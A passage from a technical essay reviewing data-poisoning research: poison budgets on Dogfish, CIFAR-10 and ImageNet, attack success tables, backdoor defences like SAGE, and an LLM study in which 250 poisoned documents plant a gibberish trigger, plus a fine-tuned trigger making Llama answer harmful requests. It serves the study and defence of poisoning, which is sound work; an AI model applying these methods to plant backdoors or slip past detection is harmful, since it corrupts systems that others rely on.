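| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% | – | 32% |

Feature collision succeeded on every Dogfish test image with a single poisoned photograph, but here it succeeds 22% of the time with 25 poisoned photographs. The ratio of features to images probably explains part of the difference. A ResNet-18 produces 512 features, and the classifier has to fit 2,500 images with them, so it lacks the spare directions that help an attacker on Dogfish.

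Ordinary training practice, which includes random crops and flips of the training images, also makes poisoning attacks less effective. When the researchers used it in the original tests, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. A Dogfish test on stored features leaves out the random crops and flips, because the features come from one fixed version of each photograph.

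Newer attacks do much better. Bullseye polytope, which puts the chosen image at the centre of the poisons in feature space, almost always works when the attacker knows the extractor. Gradient matching alters images so that training on them pushes the weights towards the mistake the attacker wants. It is the only attack that often works on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, but it succeeded on 45% of ResNet-18s and only 8% of VGG11 networks.

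Small differences in the table mean little. With 100 trials, a success rate of 22% has a 95% interval of about 15% to 31%. In the last column, bullseye polytope leads gradient matching by 11 successes to 8. An unpoisoned last-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 gets about a fifth of test images wrong, so about 2% of random trials would count as successes without any poison, unless the tester excludes those trials.

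Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. An appendix table lists 16% for feature collision and 24% for convex polytope on the first task, while the main table lists 22% and 33%. Schwarzschild and colleagues' public leaderboard lists 32% for feature collision against unseen networks on Tiny ImageNet, but their paper lists 2%.

### One per cent of what?

Most poisoning papers give the budget as a share of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and varied the number of training images to test whether reporting the share is enough.

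| Training images | 500 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 5 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| Feature collision | 46% | 67% | 72% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 98% | 82% | 26% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 43% | 55% | 53% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 2% | 4% | 92% |

Neither the share of poisoned images nor their number determines success on its own. Success varies within some rows even though the share is fixed, and it can fall as the number of poisoned images grows. A comparison at 500 images would therefore rank the attacks quite differently from one at 50,000.

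With the training set fixed at 2,500 images, raising the number of poisons from 25 to 250 increased the success rate of feature collision from 22% to 93%. The researchers describe the gains from larger poison budgets as almost always small, but this one was large.

The number of classes also affects how much of the training data an attacker can realistically control. An attacker who alters 10% of one class controls 5% of the training data in a balanced two-class task, or 90 images on Dogfish. In a balanced task with 1,000 classes, the same attacker controls 0.01%. An attacker may struggle to reach even 10% of a class by putting pictures on the web. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the names of CIFAR-10's classes, the largest single source supplied 14 of the first 100 pictures for dogs and between 5 and 9 for each of the other classes.

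### About 250 documents at every model size

The most striking evidence against measuring poison as a share of the training data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

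A poisoned document starts with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack's effect varied little between models, even though this share differed more than twentyfold.

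Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might require a larger number. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with further training on clean text.

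### Why 3% of Dogfish does not carry over

Three per cent of ImageNet's contest training set would be about 38,000 images. The 54 images that make up 3% of Dogfish would be 0.004% of that set. The Dogfish result doesn't establish either number as the amount of poison an attack on the larger set would need.

Measuring poison as a share of the training data makes sense for some indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers. Training minimises an average loss, so doubling both the clean data and the poison leaves the best weights roughly the same if the new examples resemble the old ones. This reasoning fails on Dogfish because doubling the clean data to 3,600 photographs would leave the classifier no spare directions in feature space for fitting the poison. An attacker who relied on overfitting would probably need a larger share.

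Triggers are different because clean documents almost never contain them, so adding more clean documents does little to counteract the poison. This probably explains much of why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant, though Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

A tester could measure how an attack on held-out Dogfish changes with the size of the training set by training on 1,800, 3,600 and 7,200 photographs, once with a fixed share of poisoned photographs and once with a fixed number.

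Researchers still set poisoning budgets both as a percentage of the dataset and as a number of examples. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) adds poison equal to 5% to 20% of small datasets. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses one to five poisoned rows in a table. On five of its datasets, one row changed at least 94% of the chosen predictions of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. One row changed at most 5% of the predictions of logistic regression.

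Random forests appear much more robust to a different attack, random label flipping. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped labels at random in a set of 8,000 handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels wrong, a random forest lost less than one point of accuracy, while logistic regression lost seven. A poisoning budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's aim and the type of model.

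*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* sets four separate limits on the attacker: how many training examples may change, how far their features may move, how far their labels may change, and how much the test input may change. Dogfish results would be much easier to compare if papers reported all four limits and the size of the clean training set.

### What a clean, frozen extractor leaves untested

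Dogfish normally gives the attacker no access to pretraining data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, by buying expired domain names. That share is about 40,000 images. Someone who poisoned an extractor this way could harm every classifier that people later built on it, even if they checked their own labels carefully.

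A frozen extractor also rules out many defences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods inspect or repair a finished model, while 33% change how it trains. Many of these methods look for suspicious neurons or retrain several layers. On Dogfish, only the last layer can differ between a poisoned classifier and a clean one, so these methods have little to inspect or repair.

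Accuracy on ordinary test images cannot reveal a backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on some training images and changed their labels. The trigger then worked on the resulting classifiers, two of them linear, between 97% and 100% of the time, while their accuracy on ordinary images usually fell by less than one point. A tester could add a similar patch to Dogfish photographs. Backdoors with correct labels have low success rates on Dogfish, which suggests that a frozen feature extractor would make such an attack harder if the attacker could not change labels.

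Proving safety against triggers also requires a classifier that resists changes to the test image. In a medical imaging test from *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), certified accuracy on triggered images fell below 50% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.009, even with no poison in the training data.

Dogfish has two classes, so each image has only one wrong label. With ten classes, an attacker who wants an airplane classified as a frog fails if the network classifies it as a ship, and some wrong classes are much easier to reach than others. A single success rate that counts every misclassified image doesn't distinguish between these outcomes or show how difficulty varies by class.

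### Extractors trained on the web

Many current extractors learn from web collections too large for anyone to check by hand. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes two examples. LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, filtered automatically with the CLIP network. For DINOv2, researchers started from trusted collections, including ImageNet, searched 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, and ended up with 142 million images.

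Nobody can reliably delete dogs from a collection as large as LAION-5B. If 1% of its images show a dog and a filter finds 99% of those, about 585,000 dog pictures would remain, four times as many as in the ImageNet contest's training set. The method behind DINOv2 makes deletion even harder because it involves searching for pictures that resemble ImageNet's, including its dogs. Removing the dogs from the images used to start the search would not remove dogs that the search found in other ways.

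Gupta and Passerone propose checking images before pretraining. Their detector computes features with ImageBind, another pretrained network, and trains a simple classifier to separate poisoned images from clean ones. They tested it on 176,200 images with three kinds of attack, and an SVM worked best. The detector needs poisoned examples to train on, and its user has to trust ImageBind. Detection rates also don't measure the damage that missed images would do to an extractor.

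Some defences depend on what a web-trained network has learned. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to separate poisoned training images from clean ones. This may be very useful in practice, since the defender can download CLIP, but in a Dogfish-style test the score would reflect a great deal of feature leakage.

The same problem affects few-shot tests, in which a classifier gets only a handful of labelled images per class. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92% with three poisoned images on Tiered-ImageNet. That dataset draws its training and test classes from different broad categories, but captioned web images used to train an extractor probably include both sets of classes.

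### How researchers test attacks and defences now

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that average success rates are misleading. They used the unified benchmark's code to attack 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine classes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 image-class combinations succeeded in all eight trials, and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

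They predict which images are hard to attack without running any attack. Their simplest measure is

EPA = correct predictions of the image ÷ all predictions of it,

counted over many clean training runs and every epoch within them. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 epochs, or 4,000 predictions per image. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on images with a low score, but as little as 47% of the time for some classes on images with a high one.

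A second measure is the smallest single step in the weights that would produce the wrong prediction. It is especially easy to compute for a linear classifier. A step of size η along the features h(t) of the test image changes its score by η|h(t)|², so the step needed is about

|w·h(t)| / |h(t)|².

A tester could quickly sort all 600 Dogfish test images by this number and report attack results separately for the easiest and hardest.

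Xu and colleagues want evaluations to focus on the hardest images, because success on easy ones is weak evidence that an attack is strong. The easy images matter more for defence, since an attacker who can choose a victim will choose one of those, so the researchers suggest that defenders find and protect them first.

In SAGE, a recent defence, Han and colleagues assume that an expert has checked a small number of training images and confirmed some as clean and some as poisoned. The method compares every other image with these in feature space and takes a weighted vote of their labels, with closer images counting for more. The defender then discards the images that appear to be poisoned.

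The researchers trained the extractor on CIFAR-100 and tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, so that the defence would not benefit from earlier training on the data under attack. Any outlier filter tested on Dogfish needs the same precaution, because leakage improves a filter that uses Inception features even if it does not improve the classifier.

The evaluation of the SAGE defence covered seven attacks in which the poisoned images have correct labels. It measured attack success, the accuracy of the retrained classifier, and how much data the defence discarded. Against single-image attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, kept attack success to 5% or less, and discarded under 2% of the data, including fewer than 520 clean images. The accuracy and the discarded data matter because a defence can stop an attack by deleting almost everything. One competing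 method suppressed backdoors better than SAGE, but it discarded so much data that the classifier's accuracy fell below 50%.

The weak point is that an expert must first find a handful of poisoned images to start from. This may be difficult, because professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images with correct labels in a study that Han and colleagues cite.

Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defence papers they reviewed used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Few papers tested attacks whose poisoned images were correctly labelled, or an attacker who knew the defence. When Abad and colleagues retested selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

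Choosing a defence's settings on the test task is another common way to overstate how well it works. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) avoids this by choosing settings on other pairs of handwritten digits, such as fours and nines, before testing on ones and sevens. Someone testing on dogs and fish could likewise choose the settings on birds and trucks.

### Small pieces of ImageNet

Dogfish seems to be absent from new experiments in 2025 and 2026, although researchers still cite the papers that introduced it. The closest recent tests use other data. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* flips labels in 15 datasets of text, tables and small images, including a task of telling pullovers from shirts. For several text datasets, it compares simple word features with features from BERT, a pretrained language model. In four of the five comparisons, the attack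 needed fewer flips with BERT's features. There are 768 BERT features and only 300 simple word features, and the larger number may make wrong labels easier to fit.

Researchers often use Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, as a smaller substitute for the full dataset. It has 9,469 training and 3,925 test images, according to *BDFirewall* (2025), which uses it to test a backdoor defence for models that users can only query. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether a consumer authority could catch a company that sells models with hidden behaviour. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of its own and checks which group the company's model resembles.

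Other papers use Imagenette to check that a method still works on larger images. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that its Imagenette results closely match those on three other datasets, but its table shows an exception. After the defence, a simple patch backdoor still worked between 63% and 92% of the time on Imagenette, compared with at most about 16% on the others. Papers often use Tiny ImageNet for the same purpose. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) calls Tiny ImageNet large-scale, though its images are far smaller than the photographs in Dogfish.

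Imagenette's ten classes include one fish, the tench, and one dog, the English springer, with about 950 training images each, so anyone could build a small dog-against-fish task from a public, documented dataset. The task would cover only one dog breed and one fish species, and an ordinary ImageNet feature extractor would already have been trained on both.
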